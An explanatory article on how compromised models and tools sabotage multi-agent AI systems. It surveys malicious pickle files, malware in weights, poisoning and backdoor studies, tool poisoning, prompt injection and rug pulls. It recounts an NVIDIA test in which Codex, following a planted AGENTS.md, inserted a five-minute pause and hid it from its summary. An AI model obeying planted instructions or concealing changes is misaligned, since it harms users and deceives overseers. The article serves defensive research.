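# Malicious agents in multi-agent AI systems: how compromised models and tools sabotage shared tasks

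## How AI agents share a task, and what makes one of them malicious

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that work together on one task. Each agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages. Companies and researchers build these systems because a large job often splits into parts that suit different specialists or can run at the same time. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a health management system in which one agent collects data, another analyses it, a third writes reports and a fourth deals with the user.

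Dividing a task among agents gives an attacker an opening, because the agents have to act on one another's messages. An agent under an attacker's control can send messages that look like normal work but waste the other agents' time, increase costs or spoil the result. Researchers call such an agent malicious. The way agents share work makes a malicious agent hard to distinguish from an honest one, or from one that just performs poorly.

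### How an orchestrator runs a task

Besides its model, an agent has instructions that guide its work, an interface to users and other agents, and often a memory of past work, a store of knowledge and a set of tools (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent*). A tool is external software that an agent can call, such as a search service, a database or a code runner. Two agents may well run on the same model. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, counts them as two if others can address each one separately and the output of one can affect the other.

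Coding products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor let one agent manage the others. This agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of delegation, describes each sub-agent as working on its own part in a separate context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), with only a short list of permitted tools, and returning its result to the orchestrator.

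A party hands over part of the work by sending a message called a sub-task request. The sender is the delegator, and the party that accepts the request is the delegatee. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress that the delegatee takes on authority and some responsibility for the outcome along with the work.

*Agents that Matter* (2026) describes one such system in detail. The lead agent first writes a plan that gives each worker an objective and a focus. The workers then search documents or take other actions, which the lead agent has no tools to do itself. The lead agent reads their findings as they come in, sends short coordinating messages, and decides after each round whether the team has enough evidence to answer. When the team has enough, or when the rounds or time run out, the lead agent writes the final answer from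 all the workers' findings.

Requests that go beyond the first plan can be a normal part of good work. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), for example, an orchestrator that finds a gap or a disputed claim in a worker's report can order another search or a verification, within fixed limits on rounds and time.

Sub-tasks also depend on one another. The planner in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) records this as a graph, in which each sub-task is a point and the arrows between points show which sub-tasks depend on which. A small invented case shows what the dependencies do to the timing. A user asks for a report, and an orchestrator hands out four sub-tasks. A research agent takes 10 minutes to gather sources. A data agent takes 6 minutes to prepare the figures, and works at the same time. A writing agent needs both results before it can start, and takes 8 minutes. A checking agent then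 takes 4. Where steps follow one another their times add up, as *EffGen* (2026) sets out for sequential pipelines; where they run in parallel, only the slowest counts. With no faults and no attacker, the report takes

max(10, 6) + 8 + 4 = 22 minutes.

Running the same four steps one after another would take 28. The example leaves out the time the orchestrator spends on planning and assembly. *EffGen* puts the manager's synthesis at 15 to 20 per cent of the total time in a manager-and-worker system.

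### Tokens and the cost of a message

The resources a task uses can be measured in time or in tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes text. A token may be a word or a piece of a word. The model does computing work for every token it reads or writes, and commercial providers commonly charge by the token, so a token count indicates both computing effort and money spent. Tomašev and colleagues count token usage, access fees and energy among the costs of a delegated task. Before any work starts, the planner in *AdaptOrch* (2026) estimates how many tokens each sub-task will use.

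Every agent's tokens add to the cost of a task, even when its work doesn't make the task take longer. In the 22-minute report, for example, the data agent's six minutes add nothing to the wait because the research takes longer anyway. Text is also billed again each time another agent reads it. If the research agent writes 5,000 tokens of notes, and the orchestrator, the writing agent and the checking agent each read them in full, the bill covers 5,000 tokens written and 15,000 read.

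*AOrchestra* (2026) states the trade-off between results and cost as a formula. Its orchestrator should maximise the expected value of

success − λ × cost,

where success is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, cost may count tokens, tool calls, delay or money, and λ sets how much the designer cares about cost. An attacker can lower that score from either end. A spoiled result turns the 1 into a 0, and needless work raises the cost even when the final answer is right.

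### Centralised, peer-to-peer and layered systems

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses three topologies. In a centralised system, one coordinator assigns the work and collects the results, as in ChatDev, a system for writing software. In a peer-to-peer system, the agents talk to one another directly and may vote on an answer. Generative Agents, a simulation whose characters interact freely with no controller, is a peer-to-peer system without voting. In a layered system, the upper agents plan the work and combine the results, while the lower ones carry out specialised parts.

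The report example is centralised because the writing agent gets the research notes through the orchestrator and has no direct channel to the research agent. In a peer-to-peer version, the research agent would send its notes straight to the writing agent, which could reply and ask for more. In a layered version, the research agent might have three search agents under it and pass only a summary upwards.

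Peer-to-peer work can also take the form of a relay. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which each agent does the part of the task it can handle, then forwards the original task, all the work done so far and whatever remains to the next agent. It chooses that next agent itself, using a registry in which agents advertise their abilities. The agents can belong to different operators. The plan develops one hop at a time, and no agent ever holds the whole of it. Relays also make agents reread a lot of text. If five agents each add 1,000 tokens of work, the second reads 1,000 tokens of earlier work, the third reads 2,000 and so on, for a total of 10,000 even when nothing goes wrong.

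The topology determines which participants can notice trouble. An orchestrator reads everything its workers return, so it can at least compare one worker's requests with another's, but Xie and colleagues observe that it is also a single point of failure. Hop-by-hop delegation removes that point of failure, but leaves no participant with a full view. Laws and colleagues argue that this makes an attack harder to detect and to trace to the agent responsible.

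Researchers don't always apply these labels in the same way. Xie and colleagues give CAMEL, in which one agent plays a user and another plays an assistant, as an example of a layered system. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) classify it as flat in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, which sorts systems into linear, flat and hierarchical. Some designs also mix structures, such as the hybrid in *Agents that Matter*, which has a lead agent but lets workers see one another's findings. When reading a result about "layered systems", it therefore helps to check which systems the researchers ran.

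### Faulty, compromised and malicious agents

A faulty agent harms the task by making mistakes, with no attacker involved. Huang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that writes buggy code, which other agents then run.

A compromised agent is one whose model, tools, instructions or memory an attacker has altered or controls. In an attack described by He and colleagues, a user asks a health application for reviews of doctors. One review, written by the attacker, contains an instruction to book an appointment, and an agent that obeys it makes a booking the user didn't request. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. An attacker can also compromise an agent through a tool or through the model itself, which can contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular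 input is present.

A malicious agent acts against the shared task because an attacker intends it to. The attacker may have compromised an honest agent or planted a hostile one from the start. Xie and colleagues describe a case of planting in which the attacker is the vendor, a company that deploys a commercial multi-agent system and gives one agent a role whose purpose is to use up tokens.

The terms "compromised" and "malicious" overlap, since the first describes who controls an agent and the second describes what the agent does. An agent with an untriggered backdoor is compromised, but it may do its job well for months. Calling an agent malicious does not imply that the model has any ill will. The attacker intends the harm, and the model may process a planted instruction as part of its assignment.

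Suppose the writing agent in the report example sends the orchestrator this message: "Please have the data agent check the figures against a second source before I go on." An honest agent would send this if it had found a real discrepancy. A faulty agent might send it after misreading a table. A compromised agent might send it because a web page quoted in the research notes contained an instruction to demand second checks, and a planted agent might send it because its role is to delay the report. The wording could be the same each time, and so could the orchestrator's reply. To tell the cases apart, the orchestrator would have to check the figures themselves or how often this agent has asked before.

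Xie and colleagues built their attacks on this resemblance. Their malicious agents write fluently and stay within their assigned roles, and they count an attack as successful only if it does damage and is hard to recognise. The receiving agent has little reason to object, since a request to check some figures, for example, breaks no rule. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference", borrowed from the study of human organisations, for the range of instructions that a delegatee carries out without scrutiny. They write that safety filters and system instructions set this range in present AI systems, and that a model complies with any request that does not break a hard rule.

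The difference between error and malice may not matter much for measuring damage. Huang and colleagues simulate "clumsy" and malicious agents by the same two methods, either rewriting an agent's profile so that it makes subtle errors or inserting errors into its messages. But the difference matters a good deal when predicting and repairing the damage. A faulty agent doesn't time its errors to do harm, and a second worker on the same sub-task may catch them. A malicious agent can behave well until an attack is worthwhile. Laws and colleagues assume agents of this kind, whose behaviour can change with the situation; computer scientists call such behaviour Byzantine. Repeating a step with a compromised agent gives the attacker another chance to do harm.

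### Where an attacker can stand

Yang and colleagues sort attackers by the place where their influence starts, and distinguish four positions.

| Position | What the attacker controls | Example in the report task |
|---|---|---|
| Outside content | Material or services outside the system | A web page that the research agent reads |
| User | An authorised user's access to the system | The account that orders the report |
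| Member agent | One or more of the participating agents | The writing agent |
| Shared infrastructure | Common components such as the coordinator, the message router, the shared data store or the monitoring | The orchestrator, or the store that holds the notes |

In this scheme, a compromised orchestrator falls under infrastructure because it is a shared component. This classification also fits the orchestrator's greater power over the task. A malicious writing agent can ask for a second check of the figures, but the orchestrator decides whether the check happens, who does it and what the user reads.

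A malicious member is more limited. In the hop-by-hop systems of Laws and colleagues, it knows which other agents exist and what abilities they advertise, and it sees the user's original task and the work that has reached it so far. It can ignore a task, wait, or send any message it likes, including a misleading request. It cannot read messages between other agents or forge messages from them.

An attacker's starting position does not determine how far their influence spreads. Yang and colleagues trace one attack in which text from outside enters the system, trusted agents relay it, and it reaches an agent with the authority to write code or send email. Each step can look valid on its own. An outsider can thus gain the same reach as a member without joining the system, and a supplier who ships a model with a backdoor in effect becomes a member once someone builds an agent on that model. Yang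 and colleagues therefore want a threat model, which states what a defender assumes about the attacker, to specify what the attacker can alter and which property the defence protects, as well as the attacker's starting position.

### From warnings to experiments

Researchers have warned about malicious agents for nearly as long as multi-agent AI systems have existed. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Wireless Multi-Agent Generative AI*, described agents on wireless devices that create sub-tasks and send them to one another, and noted that agents instructed to be helpful can be vulnerable to malicious attacks. Surveys from 2024 were more specific. *Large Model Based Agents* (2024) warned that attackers may compromise or impersonate member agents to disrupt shared work, and *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) warned that compromised members could make a whole system collapse.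 He and colleagues added that a malicious agent could influence how a group distributes its resources and tasks, though they illustrated the harm with scenes from a virtual town and did not measure it.

Huang and colleagues put one faulty agent at a time into six existing systems and measured how much performance fell. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, found that agents seldom refused even openly malicious tasks, and that some went ahead with requests they had flagged as possibly malicious. In tests by Laws and colleagues, a single malicious agent caused up to 100 per cent of tasks to fail, and attacks designed to increase costs raised token use by up to 7.7 times. Those figures are the worst results from several attacks, tested on one set of problems with two models, in a system with no orchestrator to intervene.

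## Compromised models: hidden code and hidden behaviour

The phrase "a neural network with embedded malicious code" can mean three things. The file that stores the network may run a program when someone opens it. The network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers it learns in training, may have a program hidden among them. Or the network may have learned a backdoor in training, with no program involved. Each of these can lead an agent to send a sabotage request, a sub-task request that an attacker designed to delay the task or worsen its result. They do so in different ways, and a check that catches one can be useless against another.

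### Model files that run code

Developers share a trained model as a file, which users load to rebuild the model in memory. Some file formats, such as SafeTensors, hold only the weights and can't run code. Others hold instructions for rebuilding the model. The most common of these is pickle, a Python format whose instructions can call functions on the user's computer. An attacker can write a pickle file that calls a function to start a program, which may run before the model produces any output.

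Suppose the operator of the report-writing system described earlier downloads such a file for the writing agent. The hidden program contacts the attacker and runs with the same permissions as the software that runs the model. If those permissions cover the agent's settings or its message channel, the attacker can rewrite the agent's instructions or send messages in its name. The orchestrator then receives a request from the writing agent for a second check of the figures. This attack can work even if the model's weights are sound.

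Ali and Case (2026) report the newest counts of malicious files in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. Their system, ModelShield, loads each model in an isolated process, gives it made-up input and records its requests to the operating system. They scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, about one in 2,600. They found none among 40,000 models on two other sites, ModelScope and Kaggle. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones, about one in 2,100.

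Ali and Case classify only four of these 146 files as real-world malware. One was presented as a language model that needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was just 10.2 kilobytes. It gave the attacker remote control of the user's machine and was downloaded 108 times in the three days before ModelShield flagged it.

Other published counts are much larger. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, out of 4.47 million model versions. Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, flags any ability to run code, whatever its purpose, so its total covers models that could carry an attack, whether or not they do.

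Most scanners read a file without loading it and look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. The four scanners that Ali and Case tested detected 29, 56, 80 and 93 per cent of the 41 malicious models. Attackers can get past scanners by calling an unlisted function that does the same job, or by compressing the file in a way the scanner can't unpack. The scanners also raise many false alarms. Between them, they flagged 565 of 10,000 models, and only 8 of those flagged were malicious.

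ModelShield found 5 of those 8, so its own counts are probably too low. It reports a file only if something harmful happens during the test, so it misses programs that wait for a certain date or input, or that attack only Windows machines. On an older collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files, it raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the malicious ones. Most of those 37 did only harmless things when run, such as printing a message.

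A format that can't run code removes the problem, provided people use it. *PickleBall* (2025) tracked the formats of popular models on Hugging Face over about two years and forecast that pickle would remain a risk for the next few years. *PickleBall* also introduced a loader that permits only the functions a given software library needs. In Ali and Case's tests, the loader blocked all 84 malicious files but also rejected 51 of the 252 harmless ones. Avoiding pickle isn't enough, because attackers can also misuse legitimate operations in a TensorFlow format to leak files or run commands.

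Digital signatures address a different risk, that of someone tampering with a file on its way to the user. A signature lets the user check who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since. An attacker can sign a malicious file, so the check helps only when the user has good reason to trust the signer.

### Programs hidden in the weights

A model's weights are numbers with many digits, and the last few digits of each barely affect what the model does. An attacker can overwrite those digits with pieces of a program, for example by changing a weight from 0.7318264 to 0.7318291. A large model has billions of weights that can hold code this way. In 2021, researchers hid malware in the weights of image-recognition networks, which still classified pictures well.

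Running the model does not run the hidden program, because the computer only does arithmetic with the weights. Separate software, called an extractor, has to read the digits, put the program together and start it. The attacker must get the extractor onto the machine by some other route, such as a compromised tool or a pickle file. Once the hidden program is running, it can reach the agent's settings and messages just as a program from an unsafe model file can. An attacker who can run an extractor can already run code on the machine, so the weights serve mainly to hide a large program from checks on downloads.

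SafeTensors keeps the extractor out of the model file, but it still stores the altered digits. ModelShield checks a model file for ordinary program files before loading it, so it would miss pieces scattered across the weights. Its counts of malicious models therefore don't cover dormant payloads. Testing the model's answers won't help either, since they hardly change. A signature does reveal the tampering if the attacker altered the weights after an honest developer signed them. Developers also often round weights to fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, which would destroy anything stored in the digits they drop.

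### Backdoors learned in training

A trained backdoor contains no code for a scanner to find. *Kerkoporta* (2026) defines one by the trigger the attacker adds to an input, the output the attacker wants in response, and the share of training examples that contain both. The model learns to associate the trigger with the output in the same way it learns everything else.

Such a backdoor can make an agent act because a tool call is model output. The model writes a short structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, and the agent's software carries it out. Requests to other agents can work the same way. An attacker therefore adds training examples that pair a trigger with a harmful request. When an agent built on the resulting model reads a document or message containing the trigger, perhaps months later, the model writes the request and the software sends it.

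In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), researchers trained a model to steal user data when it encountered a trigger, using 2,500 examples for each trigger. In each example, the model gathered stored information about the user, sent it out in a call that looked like an ordinary search, and then answered the user's question helpfully. An attacker could presumably use the same method to train a model to request needless checks, but the experiment did not test this.

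An attacker can publish a finished model with a backdoor, or slip poisoned examples into the data someone else uses for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a job. A more ambitious attacker can put poisoned documents on the web and hope developers collect them for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Researchers used to assume that poisoning pretraining required controlling a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

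Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each document had an ordinary passage, then a trigger, then gibberish, so that a successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

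Inserting 250 documents into the training text poisoned models of every size, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-weight model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The researchers measured how much less predictable the text became after the trigger and counted a rise of 50 on their scale as a success. With 250 documents, the rises exceeded 200.

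The figure of 250 applies to a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which would be a poor way to sabotage a team because an orchestrator would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues did not test harmful actions by agents, or whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

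In an earlier study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that some survived safety training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that one kind of safety training may even have taught models to recognise the backdoor's trigger better.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining to a working agent. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing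 a particular company's name, which a user's own request might already contain.

The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Weights in the model | Trigger: ordinary file path | Trigger: rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The rates look high because a set of 32 attempts counts as a success if any one of them succeeds. An agent that misbehaves on 8 per cent of attempts would score about 93 per cent by this measure. Hu and colleagues defend the choice because a deployed agent meets its trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair for an attack that takes over a machine, but the rate per attempt would matter more for sabotage that works by adding up small delays.

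The results depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing normal practice, gave the 92.7 per cent, while sample conversations that showed an assistant obeying the trigger gave 3.2 per cent. The prose documents were also harder for filters to detect, because ordinary prose contains fewer signs of poisoning.

This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the training text contained roughly 500,000 of them. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500 and used the rare string, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, though they tested this in only one training run. The findings of Souly and colleagues therefore do not show that 250 web pages are enough to take over an agent. The success rate rose with model size at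 every step that Hu and colleagues tested, but their largest model is small by current standards, and the harmful command was always the same text.

Ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 for a clean one, and they never issued the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks. Retraining on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor either. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early agent backdoor, BadAgent, whose success rate hardly fell after such retraining. It also covers an attack in which common safety tools screened the poisoned training data and flagged none of the samples.

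A safer file format does not remove a trained backdoor, because the backdoor consists of ordinary weights. A signature may give false comfort, since a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web text will sign the model in good faith. As Xiao, Feng and Zhang (2026) write in *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger*, signing helps to establish where a model came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that it will behave safely.

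Monitoring what the agent does is more promising. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) summarises work by Pallakonda and colleagues, who trained agents to leak passwords and similar secrets once the date reached a chosen year. Standard alignment benchmarks missed the backdoor, but monitoring tool calls caught it. This kind of leak is relatively easy to recognise because an agent has no legitimate reason to send passwords to a stranger. A needless request for a second check would be much harder to spot.

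### A model that misbehaves only in a team

The hardest case for a tester is a model that behaves well alone and badly only among other agents. Wang and Mannby (2026) trained such a model in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write secure code when it appeared to be working alone, and code with one security flaw when its output appeared to be going to other agents. They then tested it on 18 new programming tasks, changing only the surrounding text that described who had asked for the code and who would use it.

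The model wrote no flawed code in 108 attempts when the text described a single agent, but nearly every attempt contained a flaw when it described several. Single-agent prompts full of multi-agent vocabulary, such as "orchestrator", also produced no flaws, so the words alone did not cause the flaws. Promising human review made little difference, as 105 of 108 multi-agent attempts still had a flaw. An independent code scanner confirmed the contrast, though it found flaws in only about 67 per cent of the multi-agent attempts.

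After 108 trials with no failures, a tester would normally conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below about 3 per cent. That would be right for single-agent work, but the true rate in the team setting was close to 100 per cent, and no number of further single-agent tests would have revealed it. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) similarly argues that repeating single-agent tests on every model in a team does not capture how the agents depend on one another.

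Still, this model passes every evaluation only if none of them mentions a team. Running the same tasks with and without a team in the description exposes it quickly. Wang and Mannby gave an AI auditor a mixed, unlabelled sample of 36 outputs and repeated the exercise ten times. When asked only whether the model had a hidden policy, the auditor said yes all ten times, but it also said yes nine times out of ten for a clean model. When asked what triggered the behaviour, it named the multi-agent setting nine times for the backdoored model and never for the clean one.

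The experiment used models from only one family, and they read descriptions of a team but never worked in one. It covered only attacks that put flaws in code, not sabotage requests. An attacker might struggle to make the behaviour carry over to a real team, where the cues could differ from those in training. When given unfamiliar cues, a version trained on three kinds of cue wrote flawed code in 18.5 per cent of attempts. A version trained on nine kinds did so in 97.6 per cent, although it also had more training examples.

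Xiao and colleagues designed a backdoor that is harder to trigger by accident. Each poisoned agent includes a subtle cue in its messages and, in effect, counts how many other agents have shown the cue in their latest visible message. It works normally while the count is below a hidden threshold, T, and pursues the attacker's goal when the count is T or higher. An agent doesn't count itself, so the attack needs at least T + 1 poisoned agents, even when all the agents can see one another's messages. With a threshold of 2, a tester who runs one or two copies of the model will see nothing wrong, but adding a third will activate all three. Xiao and colleagues report few activations below the threshold in tests on six question-answering and two tool-use benchmarks.

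An operator who builds many agents on the same poisoned model can put several poisoned agents into one team without the attacker having to place them there. The team's topology also matters, since an orchestrator that passes on only some messages may keep a worker from seeing enough cues to reach the threshold.

A tester can cover both of these designs by running several copies of a model together and comparing their work with that of a single copy. But the comparison works only for conditions the tester thinks to vary, so it would miss a backdoor that also requires a certain year or an ordinary-looking file path. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that an attacker could train different hidden behaviours into different agents, in which case several copies of one model would not reproduce the attack. Attackers can also split a backdoor across several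 tools, as *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes, and tests of the models would not detect it.

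## Compromised tools: malicious code and malicious instructions

An agent with a sound model can still harm a shared task if one of its tools is compromised. The tool may do the damage itself or supply text that leads the agent to send a sabotage request.

### What an agent sees of a tool

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, released by the AI company Anthropic in November 2024, for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A program called an MCP server offers one or more tools, and an agent's software requests a list of them when it connects. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs the tool accepts (Padilla, *Exposed by Design*, 2026). The model reads these entries to decide which tool to call and what to send it. The server then runs the tool and returns a result, which the model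 also reads.

An agent does not normally see the code of the tools it uses. Suppose the data agent in the report-writing example uses a currency converter. The agent sees the converter's name, a sentence about what it does, the inputs (an amount and two currencies) and, after each call, a number. From this information, the agent cannot tell whether the code also copies every figure to a stranger or makes every tenth result 2 per cent too high.

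Users may not see the malicious instructions in a tool's description. AI Central's *The Model Context Problem* describes a tool that looks like a simple calculator to the user, but the description the model reads contains instructions to hand over the user's private login key.

Some servers run on the user's own machine with the user's permissions. Others run on the publisher's machines, where the user can't inspect the code. Agents can also load skills, which are written instructions for a particular kind of job, sometimes with scripts attached. A skill's instructions go straight into the model's context, so the text is often the main danger.

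### Harmful code

An attacker can put harmful code in a tool so that it runs when someone installs the tool or when an agent calls it. MCP servers and skills reach users through the same public registries as ordinary software, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package security problems for AI agents*, points out that they therefore have the same weaknesses, including hijacked maintainer accounts and malicious uploads. Coding agents add another weakness, because a model sometimes invents the name of a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register that name and wait for an agent to install the package.

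A better model offers little protection against malicious code in a tool, because the model can't see that code run. One malicious MCP package, postmark-mcp, secretly copied the attacker on every email an agent sent. A malicious currency converter could wait a minute before each answer or return slightly wrong rates, and the data agent would pass the errors on without detecting them. Limiting a tool's permissions can stop it from reading private files, but not from giving wrong answers.

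### Instructions in descriptions and results

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. The model reads the description when the agent connects, so a poisoned tool can influence an agent that never calls it. For example, the converter's description might require another agent to confirm every converted figure. The data agent would then repeatedly ask the orchestrator for confirmation, and would appear to the orchestrator to be merely careful.

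*MCP-ITP* (2026) credits Beurer-Kellner and Fischer with first showing how serious this attack could be. It also reports that instructions designed for a tool's results are much less effective when an attacker moves them into a tool's description. Success rates for one kind of injection are therefore of little use for predicting success rates for the other.

Published success rates for these attacks vary widely. AI Central reports results from MCPTox, an August 2025 benchmark that tested 20 agents on 1,312 malicious cases built around 45 real MCP servers. The attacks succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time against the worst performer, which used OpenAI's o1-mini, and more capable models tended to do worse because they followed instructions better. All the models tested are now old. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) cites a later study across several agent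 frameworks in which 22.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without any framework defences. The two tests used different attacks, so the lower figure doesn't show that models have become safer.

Malicious instructions can also arrive in the text a tool returns, as with the attacker's review of a doctor described earlier, even when the tool's own code and description are harmless. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes a case called ContextCrush, in which a coding agent fetched the documentation for a software library. The documentation contained hidden instructions to read local files and post their contents where the attacker could collect them, while the developer saw only ordinary coding help.

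More recent models are vulnerable too. The AI Now Institute built an attack on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, running on models that included Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The user only had to ask the agent to assess a third-party library's code, and the attack led the agent to run code the user had not authorised. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that a single malicious issue (a message in a software project's public list of problems) could lead to similar attacks on agents from all three companies. The companies have since released fixes.

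An agent can't ignore every instruction in a tool's result, because some are legitimate. For example, a search tool's result may include an instruction to call the tool again for the next page. An attacker can use the same wording to prolong a chain of calls.

### Tools altered after approval

Users often approve a tool once and leave it connected. In a "rug pull" attack, someone makes an approved tool harmful. The publisher of a remote tool can change it at any time. Tools on the user's machine can change too, since many MCP servers are set to fetch the newest version whenever the agent loads them. Help Net Security notes that skills resist this attack better because they are usually fixed files that users update by hand.

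Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often published servers change. Of the 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026, 8,900 had more than one version. Of those 8,900, 40.6 per cent had changed silently at least once, keeping the same identifiers while their description or destination changed. The addresses of 370 (4.2 per cent) had moved to a different host, and the protocol does not notify users who have already installed a server when this happens. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a user's review could be out of date the same day.

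Kraishan does not claim that the 370 moves were malicious, and thinks most were routine. He argues that neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions (the names, descriptions and inputs that agents read), so if an attacker adds instructions to a tool's description in a later version, the registry's history won't show the change.

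Users can keep their own record of the tools they approve. Alfred and Bob compute a fingerprint, a short code derived from each tool's name, description and inputs, and compare it every day with the one they stored on approval. Padilla looks for faster changes by listing a server's tools twice in one session, either 30 seconds apart or before and after a call. Both checks cover only the listed text, so a remote server can change its code or results without being detected. A tool that was malicious from the start will also pass, because there is no earlier harmless version to compare it with.

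Pinning a tool, which means fixing its exact version, should stop unwanted updates, but only if the agent's software enforces it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw that let an attacker replace a trusted plugin with a malicious one in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini despite pinning. AIR sells security scanning for agent add-ons, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

### A library that made a coding agent add a delay

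A test by NVIDIA shows how harmful code and planted instructions can work together. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (20 April 2026, according to Vaughan's 2026 *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*) describes an attack on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NVIDIA's security testers asked Codex to change the greeting in a tiny program that printed "Hello, World!" The program depended on a library, a package of ready-made code, that the testers had made malicious.

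A library's code runs in the agent's workspace when the agent builds the program, even though the agent doesn't call the library as it calls a tool. The malicious library first checked whether it was running inside Codex. It did nothing unusual on an ordinary developer's machine, but inside Codex it wrote an AGENTS.md file, which developers use to give coding agents instructions for a project. Codex treats such files as trusted.

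The planted file contained instructions for Codex to insert a five-minute pause at the start of the program and leave it out of the summary. Codex was also instructed to ignore the user's request but describe the work as if it had done what the user asked. Codex inserted the pause, along with a comment instructing any AI that summarised the change not to mention it, and the summary left it out. In the altered program that NVIDIA published, the greeting is still "Hello, World!", so the user got a slower program without the change they wanted. Codex had no internet access during the test, so cutting off the network would not have prevented the attack.

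NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised library, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because the attacker must already have code running in the user's project. The program also calls the malicious library every time it runs, so the library could have caused the pause without Codex.

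The agent does make the sabotage harder to trace. The pause becomes part of the project's own code, stays there even if someone later removes the library, and looks like the work of a trusted agent. OpenAI asked NVIDIA whether a reviewer would see the change. Anyone who read this tiny program would. NVIDIA replied that reviewing changes by hand has limits, an argument that is stronger for a change thousands of lines long. In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator that read only the summary would have accepted the work, and any agent that later ran the program would have waited five minutes each time.

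The test shows that the attack can work, but NVIDIA gives no success rate. The test also took place before OpenAI replied in August 2025, so it involved a much older version of Codex than developers use now.

### How common compromised tools are

The security company OX Security scanned 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The table shows what share of the components it flagged as suspicious contained each kind of attack.

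| | Injected instructions or tool poisoning | Code that runs on installation or loading |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged MCP servers | 22% | 16% |
| Flagged agent skills | 26% | 0% |

These figures suggest that a scanner that looks only for harmful code would miss many of the suspicious servers and skills. The 22 per cent is a share of the MCP servers that OX Security flagged, not of all MCP servers. If it flagged 100 servers out of 10,000, for instance, 22 servers would contain injected instructions, or 0.22 per cent of the total. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the number flagged.

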